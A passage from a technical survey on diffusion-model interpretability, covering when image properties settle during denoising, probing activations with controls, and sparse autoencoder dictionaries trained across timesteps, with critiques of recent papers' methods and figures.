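Sammani and colleagues tested two U-Nets (Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL), one diffusion transformer (PixArt-alpha) and two transformers trained with flow matching (Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev). The properties cover people (age, gender, ethnicity, clothing, accessories and physical traits), animals and other objects, actions, materials, colours, weather, season, time of day, setting and style. Each property appears in eight contexts, such as a river in a landscape and a river in a street, which gives about 800 descriptions. With 100 seeds and 50 switching points, that comes to 4 million images for one model.

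The base run must not already show the property, but some models put mountains in most landscapes even when the prompt doesn't mention them. The researchers therefore use the same vision-language model to screen the base images and discard any seed whose image contains the property. If too few seeds remain, they also use negative guidance to push the base run away from the property.

This screening may make the crossings come out too early for common properties, because it keeps the seeds on which the model was least likely to draw the property, and negative guidance pushes them further from it. It also forces the curve to end at zero, because a switch at the very end returns the base image, which the judge has already marked as lacking the property. An auditor therefore can't estimate the judge's false positive rate from the end of the curve, and would need to label a sample of images by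 hand.

Sammani and colleagues checked whether the choice of judge matters by comparing four vision-language models. The four judges gave closely matching curves for six animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but for the abstract properties "art", "creative" and "elegant", the smallest judge gave lower success rates than the other three. Agreement between judges makes it less likely that the curves reflect a quirk of one model, though judges trained on similar data can share errors. Rewording the prompts shifted the success rates slightly but did not change the shape of the curves.

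### When different properties settle

In all five models, properties of the whole scene, including style, time of day, weather, season and colour, settle earliest and most abruptly. Interventions on features give a different answer for style, as a later section discusses. Age and gender settle around the middle of denoising. Ethnicity settles later than both in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, and accessories settle last among the properties of people.

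| Model | 70% crossing for accessories | 50% crossing for accessories |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 47% | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |

These are averages over many descriptions. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the 50% crossings have a standard deviation of 5 points. Accessories are the exception in that model too, where the 50% crossing for physical traits is already at 31%. A curve that never reaches 50% has no crossing and is left out, so the averages exclude the properties that were hardest to insert.

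The two flow matching models settle most properties earlier and more sharply than the other three. The noise schedule doesn't explain the difference for accessories. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) lists noise levels for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and at 46% progress the latent is still 77% noise. If the version that Sammani and colleagues tested follows the same schedule, the ratio a_t/s_t is about 0.3 at its 50% crossing for accessories. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, with its standard schedule, the ratio at the crossing is about 0.7. The gap between the two models is therefore wider when measured by noise instead of progress.

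Weaker guidance could explain part of the early settling. Sammani and colleagues kept each model's released settings, and Stable Diffusion 3 models typically run with weaker guidance than the older ones, so a new prompt has less influence late in the run. The models also differ in training data and text encoders, so the comparison doesn't show that flow matching itself causes early settling.

When a property is settled also depends on context. In Stable Diffusion XL, the prompt has to add a horse to a living room earlier than it has to add a cat. It can add medical scrubs later to a person in a hospital than to one in a street, but can add a suit later in the street. A baby can be added later in a playground than at a bus stop, and the reverse is true for a teenager. A change of style stops working by about 50% progress for a bowl of fruit but still works after that for a kitchen interior.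 Two properties can also affect each other when the new prompt introduces them together. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "female" and "sketch" can both be introduced later together than either can alone.

Sammani and colleagues describe unusual combinations as locking in earlier. A more literal reading is that the base image rules out some additions sooner than others. Once a living room has its sofa and table, there may be space for a cat but not for a horse. An insertion curve therefore applies only to a specific pair of prompts, and an auditor can't assume that the crossing for "horse" will be the same in another scene.

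A successful switch can also change much more than the property. A judge that checks only for old age would count a completely different old person as a success. Sammani and colleagues tested image editing on 88 prompt pairs with 20 seeds each. They compared the images before and after the switch using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common vector space. Similarity was 0.93 when they switched late, at the 30% crossing, and 0.77 when they switched early, at the 90% crossing.

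### Why removal is harder to measure

The reverse experiment starts with the concept prompt and switches to the base prompt to find when a property can no longer be removed. Removal stopped working considerably earlier than insertion, and Sammani and colleagues found the results less stable across properties and models. They give two reasons. First, a run that begins with the concept prompt is committed to the property from its first steps. Second, replacing "night" with "morning" is a different kind of change from removing an object, which makes some deletion curves steep and others gradual.

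The choice of base prompt probably adds to the problem. "A person" also describes an old person, so switching to it doesn't steer the model toward a younger one. Unlike an insertion prompt, which names the property to add, a deletion prompt only stops mentioning the property. How often the property then disappears depends partly on how common it is in images made from the base prompt alone.

### A failed switch may reflect a weak prompt

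If switching the prompt at 70% progress produces no glasses, the face may be settled, or the prompt may have little influence on the network by then. Training makes the second explanation plausible. Each training image comes with its own caption, so the network is never trained on a nearly clean picture paired with a prompt that contradicts it. At low noise, the picture also contains most of the information in the caption.

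Several experiments confirm that prompts lose influence as denoising proceeds. In Balaji and colleagues' model, image positions attend strongly to the text at high noise but mostly to an empty placeholder at low noise. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports replacing the end-of-text marker of one prompt with that of another at different points in a 50-step generation. The marker's information had passed into the image within the first few steps. Yamamoto and colleagues estimated how much each attention head in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contributes to visual attributes, and found that the share that comes through the text falls in later steps.

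The formula for the predicted clean image also limits late changes. In flow matching, this prediction is x_t − t v̂, where v̂ is the velocity the network predicts. At t = 0.1, changing one value in the predicted image by 1 requires a change of 10 in the network's output, far more than the typical size of the velocities it learned to predict. In this sense, the image is hard to change late in the run, whatever the prompt.

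Results from two papers suggest that stronger guidance can't make a new prompt take effect if it is introduced very late in denoising, though neither experiment switched prompts partway through. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) reports a test that applied guidance in only one part of the noise range. Guidance at high noise changed the layout most, at middle noise it moved the content towards the prompt, and at low noise it changed mainly local details. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly found that strong late guidance makes images more alike in fine detail. A direct test would repeat the insertion curve at several guidance strengths. If the crossing moves, the original curve partly reflected the guidance strength used.

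*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) avoids the problem by using no prompt. The model generates 32 × 32 images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Khilar paused each of 320 generations at 12 noise levels and restarted it 12 times from each level with fresh random noise, for 46,080 restarts in total. A classifier with 98.4% accuracy labelled the results. An image counted as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts from that level, and from each later one, ended in the same class as the original.

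By this test, the median image is settled as a vehicle or an animal at about 60% progress, and its exact class is settled at about 70%. The conversion uses the sampler's published noise schedule. Weak guidance can't be the reason, so the commitment is real in this model. But the exact times depend on how "settled" is defined. For pairs of animals such as cat and deer, the median is 73% progress if at most 5% of restarts may switch to the other animal, and 57% if up to 20% may. Broad distinctions settled before fine ones at every threshold Khilar tried.

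Restarts and prompt switches could be combined in a text-to-image model that uses a random sampler. From the same paused latent, a researcher would run several restarts with the base prompt and several with a concept prompt that asks for an old person. If the base restarts produce people of different ages but the concept restarts don't produce an old person, the age is not yet settled and the concept prompt is weak. If the base restarts all produce people of the same age, the age is settled, at least against fresh noise.

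### Following the predicted clean image

A cheaper method needs only the predicted clean image. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, decode it at every step and use CLIP to measure its similarity to the prompt. The similarity rises steeply at first and then levels off. They fit a smooth curve s(p) to the average scores and locate the bend where the curvature is greatest:

κ = |s″| / (1 + s′²)^(3/2)

The bend is at 11% progress for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 21% for FLUX.2-dev and 14% for Qwen-Image-2512. In a 50-step generation with FLUX.2-dev, the bend falls around step 11, when the decoded predictions already show the main layout. Yu and Lu use these times to decide where to add random variation when they train the models further. Finding the bend takes only one ordinary generation per image, whereas measuring an insertion curve requires finishing the image separately from every switching point.

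The bend at 11% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large comes far earlier than the 31% at which Sammani and colleagues could still insert physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5 half the time. The figures are compatible because the bend marks when the blur has cleared enough for CLIP to recognise what the prompt asked for, and details that the prompt left open can still change after that.

The position of the bend also depends on the units. Suppose that similarity rises as A(1 − e^(−20p)). The curvature is greatest where the slope equals 1/√2, which gives

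p = ln(20√2 A) / 20

If CLIP scores run from 0 to 1 and A is 0.2, the bend is at 9% progress. If the same scores run from 0 to 100, A is 20 and the bend moves to 32%, even though the images are the same. Bends from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same scale.

A single similarity score also hides differences between parts of the prompt. Yu and Lu compared activations from correct and incorrect images made by FLUX.2-dev. For spatial relations, the activations differed most at step 3, the earliest step recorded. For object counts, they differed most at step 7. Attributes became broadly distinguishable from step 7 onwards. Whole-image scores can miss such details even in finished pictures. Yu and Lu also compared pairs of images made from the same prompt. PickScore, which predicts human preferences, agreed with a check of each object, count and relation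 on only 52.5 to 56.7% of pairs. They did not test CLIP similarity this way, but it also gives one number for the whole image.

Asking a vision-language model about one property in each predicted image would be more specific. This method can still detect the property late, because the activations may contain information that the blurred prediction doesn't show. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from activations in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and compared it with a vision-language model that saw the decoded prediction from the same step. On 3,000 questions about details the prompt had left open, their model was more accurate at all three steps tested (21, 46 and 75% progress), especially at the earliest. It could sometimes name details that were still blurred or missing in the decoded image.

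The size of that lead is hard to interpret. The activation reader had trained on about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs, while the vision-language model had no special training on blurred predictions. A better-trained viewer might recover some of the information that seems to be missing from the same image. A language model also graded the answers, and the researchers did not check its grades against human ones. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) offers some visual evidence for the lead, showing that several layers of Stable Diffusion 2 have stable outlines and arrangements while the latent is still noisy. But a noisy latent is much harder to read than a predicted clean image, so that comparison probably exaggerates the delay. It would be fairer to train two readers on the same questions, one on activations and one on decoded predictions.

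## Reading the coming image from activations with probes

Researchers can use probes to measure how much of the finished image is readable from the activations at each step. They usually train a separate probe for each layer at each step.

### Training a probe

The researcher generates several hundred images from different prompts and starting noises, stores the activations, and labels each finished image by hand or with another model. A linear probe for one layer and one step applies the same weights at every image position. If the target is depth, the probe estimates the depth at each position. If the target is an object's outline, it gives each position a score, and a positive score marks the position as part of the object. For a class or an attribute of the whole image, such as "night", the researcher can average the activations over all positions and make one prediction per image.

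The test images should come from prompts that were not used in training, because a probe may otherwise score well by recognising the prompt instead of the property. Training one probe for each combination of sixteen layers and fifteen steps gives 240 probes, and the best score will be partly luck. It is safer to choose the layer and step on one set of images and report the score on another.

Many studies use labelled photographs instead, adding noise to each one and running the network once at the matching timestep. This takes less compute, but the probe then has to recover the original photograph rather than predict the model's own output. At early steps this is harder, because the model might denoise a heavily noised photograph into a quite different image.

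### Four controls

A probe can score high for several reasons, so a researcher should train the same probe on the noisy latent, the predicted clean image, the prompt alone, and the activations of an untrained network.

Probing the noisy latent shows how much was readable before the network processed it. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports an extreme case in which, at 50% noise, a linear probe identified the class of an image 81.07% of the time in one model and 4.56% in another. The first model denoises features from DINO, a vision network trained without labels, and the second denoises pixels. DINO features already separate many classes, so much of the difference probably comes from the input. Comparing a probe on the latent with a probe on a layer also needs care, because Stable Diffusion's latent has only 4 numbers per position,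 while the layers that researchers probe have 320 to 1,280. Giving the latent probe a patch of neighbouring positions would make the baseline fairer.

The predicted clean image shows what the network has already put into its output. In *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026), a linear probe reconstructed pixels more accurately from a transformer's last-layer activations than from the predicted clean latent. The output therefore leaves out some detail that the probe can read from the activations, even though the network computes the output from them.

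The prompt alone can predict some of what the finished image will contain, such as a dog when the prompt is "a dog on a beach". *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses probes to estimate the score that ImageReward, a model of human preferences, will give the finished image. At 20% of the way through denoising, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the real scores in all four generators tested. But the probes also receive the prompt, and some prompts are harder to illustrate than others, so the prompt alone could explain part of that correlation.

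A stricter test compares images from the same prompt. When the probe picked one of five seeds, the average ImageReward score for FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.92 to 1.79, so the probe detects differences between individual images. The size of the gain is less certain. In a separate test on 1,000 captions, picking the best of ten seeds gave a score of only about 1.36, even though choosing from more seeds should raise the score.

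*Diffusion Probe* (2026) also predicts image quality, with rank correlations of 0.76 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.72 for Qwen-Image. Its predictions were weakest at the first step and best from around the tenth. The prompt alone can't explain that improvement, because it is the same at every step.

An untrained network with random weights still combines its input in thousands of ways, and a probe may find a useful combination by chance. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) reports that a linear probe could estimate the timestep fairly well from the early layers of a randomly initialised transformer. The noise level is visible in the latent itself, so a probe that recovers it from a trained network is weak evidence of what the network learned.

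*Mean Mode Screaming* also uses a measure that can combine several controls:

gain = 1 − E(baseline + h) / E(baseline)

Here h stands for the activations and E for the squared error of a probe given the inputs in brackets. The paper's baseline was a set of simple statistics of the input, but it could equally be the prompt and the predicted clean image together. If a probe given only the baseline predicts depth with a root-mean-square error of 0.8, and adding activations lowers the error to 0.5, the gain is 1 − 0.25/0.64, or 61%, which is the share of the baseline's squared error that the activations remove.

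### History: outlines and depth

Two older studies established probing as a way to study diffusion models. In *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) probed U-Nets trained without prompts on photographs of horses and faces. For each of 18 decoder blocks and many timesteps, they trained small nonlinear probes on 20 labelled photographs to predict which part each pixel belonged to, out of 21 parts for horses or 34 for faces. The middle blocks and late denoising steps were the most informative, and the early steps contained little information about the parts. The probes could identify large parts at earlier steps than small ones.

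They then combined five blocks at 75, 85 and 95% progress into a segmentation method. With 30 labelled horse photographs, it reached a mean intersection over union of 65.0%. This score divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area. A masked autoencoder, trained to fill in hidden patches, reached 63.4%. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) also needs few labels, even on varied images. It first trains a segmentation model without labels. Fine-tuning that model on 100 labelled images then recovers 93.5% of the recall of a reference model trained on 100,000.

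Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used linear probes to predict two properties of Stable Diffusion 1.4's own output. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. Two outside models labelled the main object and scene depth in each finished image. For each property, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 16 self-attention layers at every step, using 246 images for training and 371 for testing.

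The table gives their results at step 5 (about 30% progress) and at the last step. The Dice score is twice the area where two outlines overlap, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. For depth, lower error is better. The U-Net scores are averages over decoder layers.

| Probe input | Dice, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
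| Trained U-Net | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder layer, given the same latent | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained U-Net, best result | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The outline was therefore almost as readable at step 5 as at the end. The outside depth model, run on the decoded noisy latents, failed until step 11. These controls show that the trained U-Net makes the layout far easier to read than it is in the noisy latent. But Chen and colleagues didn't test how well the layout can be read from the prompt alone or from the predicted clean image, which may already show a blurred version of it at step 5. So the comparison doesn't establish that the activations reveal the layout before the output does.

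Several differences could explain why Chen and colleagues found early steps informative when Baranchuk and colleagues did not. Chen and colleagues used prompts, predicted the model's own output instead of a noised photograph, and looked for one main object instead of 21 parts.

They also tested whether changing the activations would change the image. They shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, then adjusted decoder activations in the first five steps until the probe predicted the shifted outline. Over 1,855 such edits, the median Dice score between the requested outline and the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original image. Similar edits to depth in the first three steps lowered the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Changing activations along the directions that the probe reads can therefore move an object. A comparison with random edits of the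 same size would show how much those particular directions matter.

### Coarse and fine categories

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) compared layers and timesteps across several architectures. It used noised photographs and a small classifier with four convolutional layers, so high accuracy doesn't prove that a linear probe would succeed. The main tests used an empty prompt. Prompts that CLIP inferred from the photographs raised accuracy on pet breeds from 88.69% to 90.97%, which suggests that text can leak part of the answer.

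The next table shows their accuracy on pet breeds. DiT is a diffusion transformer, and DeepFloyd-IF is a U-Net that works on pixels.

| Model | Layer | 97.5% progress | 80% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | second decoder block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | bottleneck | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | second decoder block | 84.7% | 81.8% |
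| DiT | block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT | block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | second decoder block | 84.1% | 76.1% |

Breeds were easiest to read after the bottleneck in the U-Nets and around the middle of the transformer. On Caltech-101, a set of 101 broad categories such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came much closer to matching the second decoder block than it did for breeds. The best timestep also depended on the task. Breeds and aircraft models were easiest to read almost at the end of denoising, and the Caltech categories somewhat earlier.

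Kim and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders and checked whether each feature responded to images of one class. Their measure was the standard deviation of the class numbers among a feature's ten strongest images. On Caltech-101, this spread was 9.35 at the bottleneck and 25.61 in the third decoder block. On pets, it ranged only from 8.59 to 9.90. Ten random images from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10, so the pet features were barely purer than chance by this measure. The classifier results are stronger evidence, because class numbers are arbitrary and this measure counts breeds 1 and 2 as more alike than breeds 1 and 37.

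*Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) suggests why probes often don't work best on the last layers. In a transformer trained to predict the clean image, the early layers remove noise and expand local features, later ones spread the information over more dimensions, and the final linear layer projects it onto the prediction. A linear probe can read the clean image from early layers onwards. The final projection has to produce pixels, which are a poor format for separating categories.

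### Why accuracy peaks at intermediate noise

For noised photographs, classification accuracy usually peaks at an intermediate noise level. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, explain this with a simplified model of images. Each image has a large component that depends on its class and smaller details, of relative size δ, that don't help to identify the class. Let σ = s_t/a_t be the noise relative to the signal. An ideal denoiser that has identified the class multiplies the two components by

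class: 1/(1 + σ²)  details: δ²/(δ² + σ²)

With δ = 0.2, the factors at σ = 0.05 are 1.00 for the class and 0.94 for the distracting details, so the network keeps nearly everything. They fall to 0.96 and 0.50 at σ = 0.2, and to 0.50 and 0.04 at σ = 1. More noise removes the details faster than it removes the class. Past some point, however, the denoiser can no longer identify the class and mixes components from several classes, and accuracy falls.

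When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave the network clean images but set the timestep to a higher noise level, accuracy still peaked at an intermediate setting. The timestep alone changes how much detail the network discards, so noise in the input doesn't fully explain the peak. The peak disappeared in networks that had memorised a small training set, where accuracy fell as noise increased.

"Intermediate" can mean late in a generation. In one of their experiments on CIFAR images, probe accuracy peaked at σ = 0.06, which a flow matching model reaches at 94% progress. In the restart experiments described earlier, the median CIFAR image settled into its class at about 70%. The step at which a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor estimate of when an image's class is settled.

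Finding the best step normally requires labels. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, avoid them by comparing activations from altered and noised copies of each photograph. Along each of a set of directions, they divide the variance between photographs by the variance between copies of the same photograph. If the average ratio is λ, their score is

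ICR = 1/(1 + λ)

A lower score is better, and a ratio of 3 gives a score of 0.25. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the noise level with the lowest score also had the highest classification accuracy. The method is probably less suited to position and pose, because standard alterations such as crops and flips change those properties, and the score counts any response to the alterations as contamination.

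### A prediction in tokens that the model discards

Researchers can read the coming image from image-editing models without training a probe. These transformers process the noisy latent together with conditioning tokens, vectors that represent the input image. After the last layer, the model discards the conditioning tokens and computes its velocity from the noisy image's tokens only.

In *DiTailed*, Taioli, Coelho and colleagues (2026) passed the discarded tokens through the autoencoder's decoder. In FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2, the decoded tokens still showed the input image throughout denoising. In Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 and its distilled eight-step version, they showed a prediction of the final edited image, even when the latent was almost pure noise.

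Taioli and colleagues then fine-tuned the Qwen model with an extra loss that trains these tokens to match the target. At the first step, the decoded tokens had a CLIP similarity of 0.823 to the final image, compared with 0.723 for the predicted clean image. Those figures apply only to the fine-tuned model. The evidence for the original models is a visual comparison of decoded examples.

The input image and the instruction already determine much of the result. If the instruction is to turn a grey sofa to the right on a white background, a model could predict the outcome without using the starting noise. A researcher could test for this by generating edits from several seeds and checking whether each decoded prediction matches its own final image better than it matches the others. The FLUX result is also less conclusive than it looks, since a trained probe might find a prediction that the decoder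 can't display.

The last-layer prediction in the Qwen models has no effect on the image because the model discards it. In earlier layers, the noisy image's tokens can draw on the conditioning tokens through attention, so a prediction there could affect the image, but decoding it would not show that it does. A linear probe that beats its controls shows that the information is present and linearly readable at that layer and step, but not that the network uses it.

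## Training a feature dictionary when activations change with the step

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations without requiring the analyst to name a property in advance. In a diffusion model, a layer's activations on pure noise have a different average and spread from its activations on a nearly finished picture. The analyst can train a separate dictionary for each step, which fits that step's activations closely, or a single dictionary for all steps, which lets the analyst follow one feature through the run.

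The change in the average activation is enough to cause problems for a shared dictionary. The reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z + b uses the same offset b at every timestep, so if the average activation at timestep t is m_t, the features have to supply the difference m_t − b. Some features then represent the timestep instead of anything in the image, and they count toward the k features that TopK allows to be active at each position.

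Features of this kind also raise the usual score for reconstruction, the explained variance:

EV = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations in the test. If the test pools every step, the differences between step averages count as variance. Suppose they make up 40% of the total variance. A dictionary that captures them perfectly, along with half of the remaining variance, scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, although it explains only half of what varies between images at the same step. Computing the score separately for each step is safer.

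### A separate dictionary for each step

Tinaz and colleagues trained dictionaries for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0, 50 and 100% progress. They covered three cross-attention blocks (the bottleneck and its nearest neighbours on either side) and separated prompted from unprompted activations, giving 18 combinations. Each dictionary has 5,120 features and was trained using images for 200,000 prompts. The table gives the explained variance for the prompted activations with k = 20.

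| Block | 0% progress | 50% progress | 100% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck | 60.5% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| Bottleneck | 63.3% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| After the bottleneck | 65.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |

The first step is the easiest to reconstruct. This is even clearer for unprompted activations, where the explained variance after the bottleneck is 77.7% at the first step and 52.5% at the last. The unprompted network receives only noise at the first step, so there is probably less for the features to represent. At later steps, about half of the variance remains unexplained, and a property an auditor is looking for could be in that half.

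Training took about an hour per dictionary on one GPU, or 20 minutes for the bottleneck. At that rate, covering all fifty steps, three blocks and both sets of activations would take 300 dictionaries and about 233 hours. The larger problem is that features from different steps are not directly comparable, because each dictionary has its own numbering. Tinaz and colleagues matched features across steps by comparing their labels. The feature they matched for a cartoon style was number 1722 in all three bottleneck dictionaries. A coincidence is very unlikely with 5,120 features, so the dictionaries probably started from the same random weights and this feature kept its position during training. The features they matched for paintings and beaches had different numbers at each step.

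To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images for another 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to name and outline the objects in each finished image. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active matched the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. The labels for one feature include "field", "pasture", "lawn" and "golf course". They then summarised each feature's labels by averaging their Word2Vec vectors, which are similar for words with similar meanings.

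With these labels they could predict the layout of an image before the model had finished it. To locate a church, for example, they took the strongest features at each position, compared their word vectors with the vector for "church", and marked the positions where the similarity passed a threshold. For the nouns in 5,000 new prompts, the bottleneck features at the first step gave a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects' outlines in the finished images. Accuracy levelled off by halfway through denoising, partly because the automatic outlines were imperfect. Predictions were most accurate with features from the block after the bottleneck and least accurate with those from the bottleneck, which has only 8 × 8 positions.

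The 0.26 score is hard to interpret because Tinaz and colleagues give no baseline for chance or for guessing from the prompt alone. If an object fills a quarter of the picture, marking the whole picture scores 0.25, and marking a random quarter scores about 0.14. A guess based on the prompt could score higher, since skies are usually at the top and main subjects near the centre.

The result for unprompted features is the closest thing to a control. These features also predicted a rough layout at the first step, though less accurately. Because that half of the computation doesn't use the prompt, its predictions must come from the starting noise or from where such objects usually appear. The test with several seeds suggested earlier for image-editing models would distinguish between these two sources.

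### Training on one step and reusing the dictionary

Another option, which takes less compute, is to train the dictionary on a model that needs only one step and apply it to a model that needs many. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL that makes an image in one to four steps. They recorded block updates from single-step generations for 1.5 million prompts. Each image has 16 × 16 positions per block, which gave 384 million training vectors per dictionary. They trained dictionaries for four of the eleven cross-attention blocks, and the best had 5,120 features with k = 160.

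Without further training, the same dictionaries explained a high share of the activation variance throughout denoising on 100 images, both in SDXL Turbo running in four steps and in the original Stable Diffusion XL running in twenty. The features' strengths also became stable after the first few steps, with high cosine similarity between consecutive steps. One likely reason is that distillation left many of the original model's directions in place.

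Neither measurement shows that a feature keeps its meaning. Features can change completely over a run even when neighbouring steps are very similar. A cosine similarity of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, so twelve such changes in the same direction are enough to bring the similarity to zero. A dictionary of 5,120 directions may also fit unfamiliar activations reasonably well even if it lacks features for what the model does late in a run. Training a second dictionary on the twenty-step activations and comparing the two at each step would show how much the shortcut loses.

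Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar transfer for diffusion transformers in *D-Scope*. They trained dictionaries on SANA-Sprint, a one-step model, and reused them on its multi-step teacher, SANA. Adding single features still moved SANA's images towards the requested concepts, but with more unwanted change elsewhere than in SANA-Sprint. This is better evidence than reconstruction alone that the features share meaning across the two models. A later section covers such interventions.

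A one-step dictionary can also show how the layers' roles differ. Surkov and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, that in SDXL Turbo the block before the bottleneck sets the composition, the bottleneck holds more abstract information, the next block adds details, and the one after it fills in colour, texture and style. This order across layers within a single step is similar to the order that multi-step models show over time.

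### Giving a shared dictionary the timestep

The simplest shared design pools activations from every step and trains an ordinary SAE on them. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, add the timestep as an input. They worked with PixArt, a diffusion transformer, and trained one dictionary for each of its 28 layers. Before encoding an activation, their method rescales and shifts every channel by amounts that depend on the timestep:

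h_mod = h ⊙ (1 + scale_t) + shift_t

The symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. The scale and shift start from the values that PixArt uses to adapt its layers to the timestep. The dictionary learned from 80,000 captioned images with added noise instead of the model's own generations.

The next table gives their results, averaged over the 28 layers. They trained each kind of dictionary either on all positions in an image or on a random sixteenth of them.

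| Dictionary | Squared error, training | Squared error, validation | Cosine similarity, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, all positions | 0.0033 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Ordinary SAE, one sixteenth | 0.0025 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| With timestep, all positions | 0.0031 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| With timestep, one sixteenth | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

The timestep input lowers the validation error by 17 to 19%. It raises the cosine similarity by at most 0.009, while sampling the positions raises it by at least 0.020. The timestep input is therefore a real but small improvement over an ordinary shared dictionary.

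The high similarity is weak evidence that the features are useful. The dictionary has 73,728 features and up to 5% can be active at once, so it can use about 3,700 features to reconstruct an activation of 4,608 numbers. A close match is unsurprising with that many. Cosine similarity can also be high because activations share a large constant part. If 90% of an activation's squared length comes from an average that never changes, a dictionary that always outputs this average scores about 0.95.

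A more informative test replaced PixArt's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the noise. The loss was comparable to the unmodified model's, so the reconstructions keep most of what later layers need. But the results in the table are averaged over timesteps, so they can't show whether the timestep input evens out the error across the denoising run or reduces the number of features that represent only the step. In the abstract of the published version, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) no longer claim state-of-the-art reconstruction and describe the generation quality as "reasonable".

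He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, use a simpler timestep input, which makes its effect easier to see. They add a learned vector e_t to the activation before encoding it. With encoder weights W, offsets b and c, and activation function φ, the feature strengths are

z = φ(W(h + e_t − b) + c) = φ(W(h − b) + c + W e_t)

The last term depends only on the timestep and makes each feature easier or harder to activate at each step. If it is large enough, it can activate a feature regardless of h. The decoder has no timestep input, so the features still have to represent any change in the average activation across steps. A timestep input can therefore create the features it is meant to prevent. He and colleagues trained their dictionary only on the first half of the denoising run.

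### Sharing one dictionary across blocks

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, also share the dictionary across blocks, training a single one for all fifty steps of Stable Diffusion XL and the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. For example, feature 6223, which is active on the bodies of cats, dogs and horses, refers to the same dictionary direction in every block and at every step.

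Block updates differ in size and distribution, so Lei and Yao first divide each one by a typical size for its block. A small adapter for each block then corrects the result x:

A_b(x) = x + U_b V_b x

The learned matrices U_b and V_b have rank 16, so the correction can use only 16 independent directions. The shared encoder then computes the strengths of 10,240 features, adds a timestep term common to all blocks and a small one specific to each block, and keeps the 20 strongest. A training penalty also pulls the average feature strengths of the other three blocks towards those of the bottleneck, so some of the overlap between blocks comes from the training objective.

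The model has 28.1 million parameters, compared with 104.9 million for four separate dictionaries of the same width. Its fraction of variance unexplained (1 − EV) averages 0.400 over the four blocks. Lei and Yao report 0.492 for dictionaries of the kind that Surkov and colleagues trained. The comparison doesn't show that sharing improves reconstruction, because the two scores describe different activations: the baseline ran in its original setting, with one denoising step and no guidance. If the fifty-step test pools all steps, differences between step averages also count as explained variance. A fair baseline would be four separate dictionaries trained and tested on the same fifty-step activations.

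Tests that removed one component at a time support the adapters more strongly than the timestep terms. Removing the adapters reduced the number of effectively independent directions in the dictionary from 433 to 187. To test the timestep terms, Lei and Yao listed the ten features most associated with each of eight concepts at two different parts of the run, then measured the overlap between the lists as shared features divided by all features in either list. Removing the timestep terms reduced this overlap only from 0.735 to 0.720.

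The lists were less stable when the starting noise changed. Their overlap was 0.525, or about seven of the ten features, compared with 0.737 for the one-step dictionaries. Lei and Yao attribute this to random differences that accumulate over fifty steps, and they average over several seeds to reduce the effect. An auditor who identifies a concept's features from a single seed could miss some of them.

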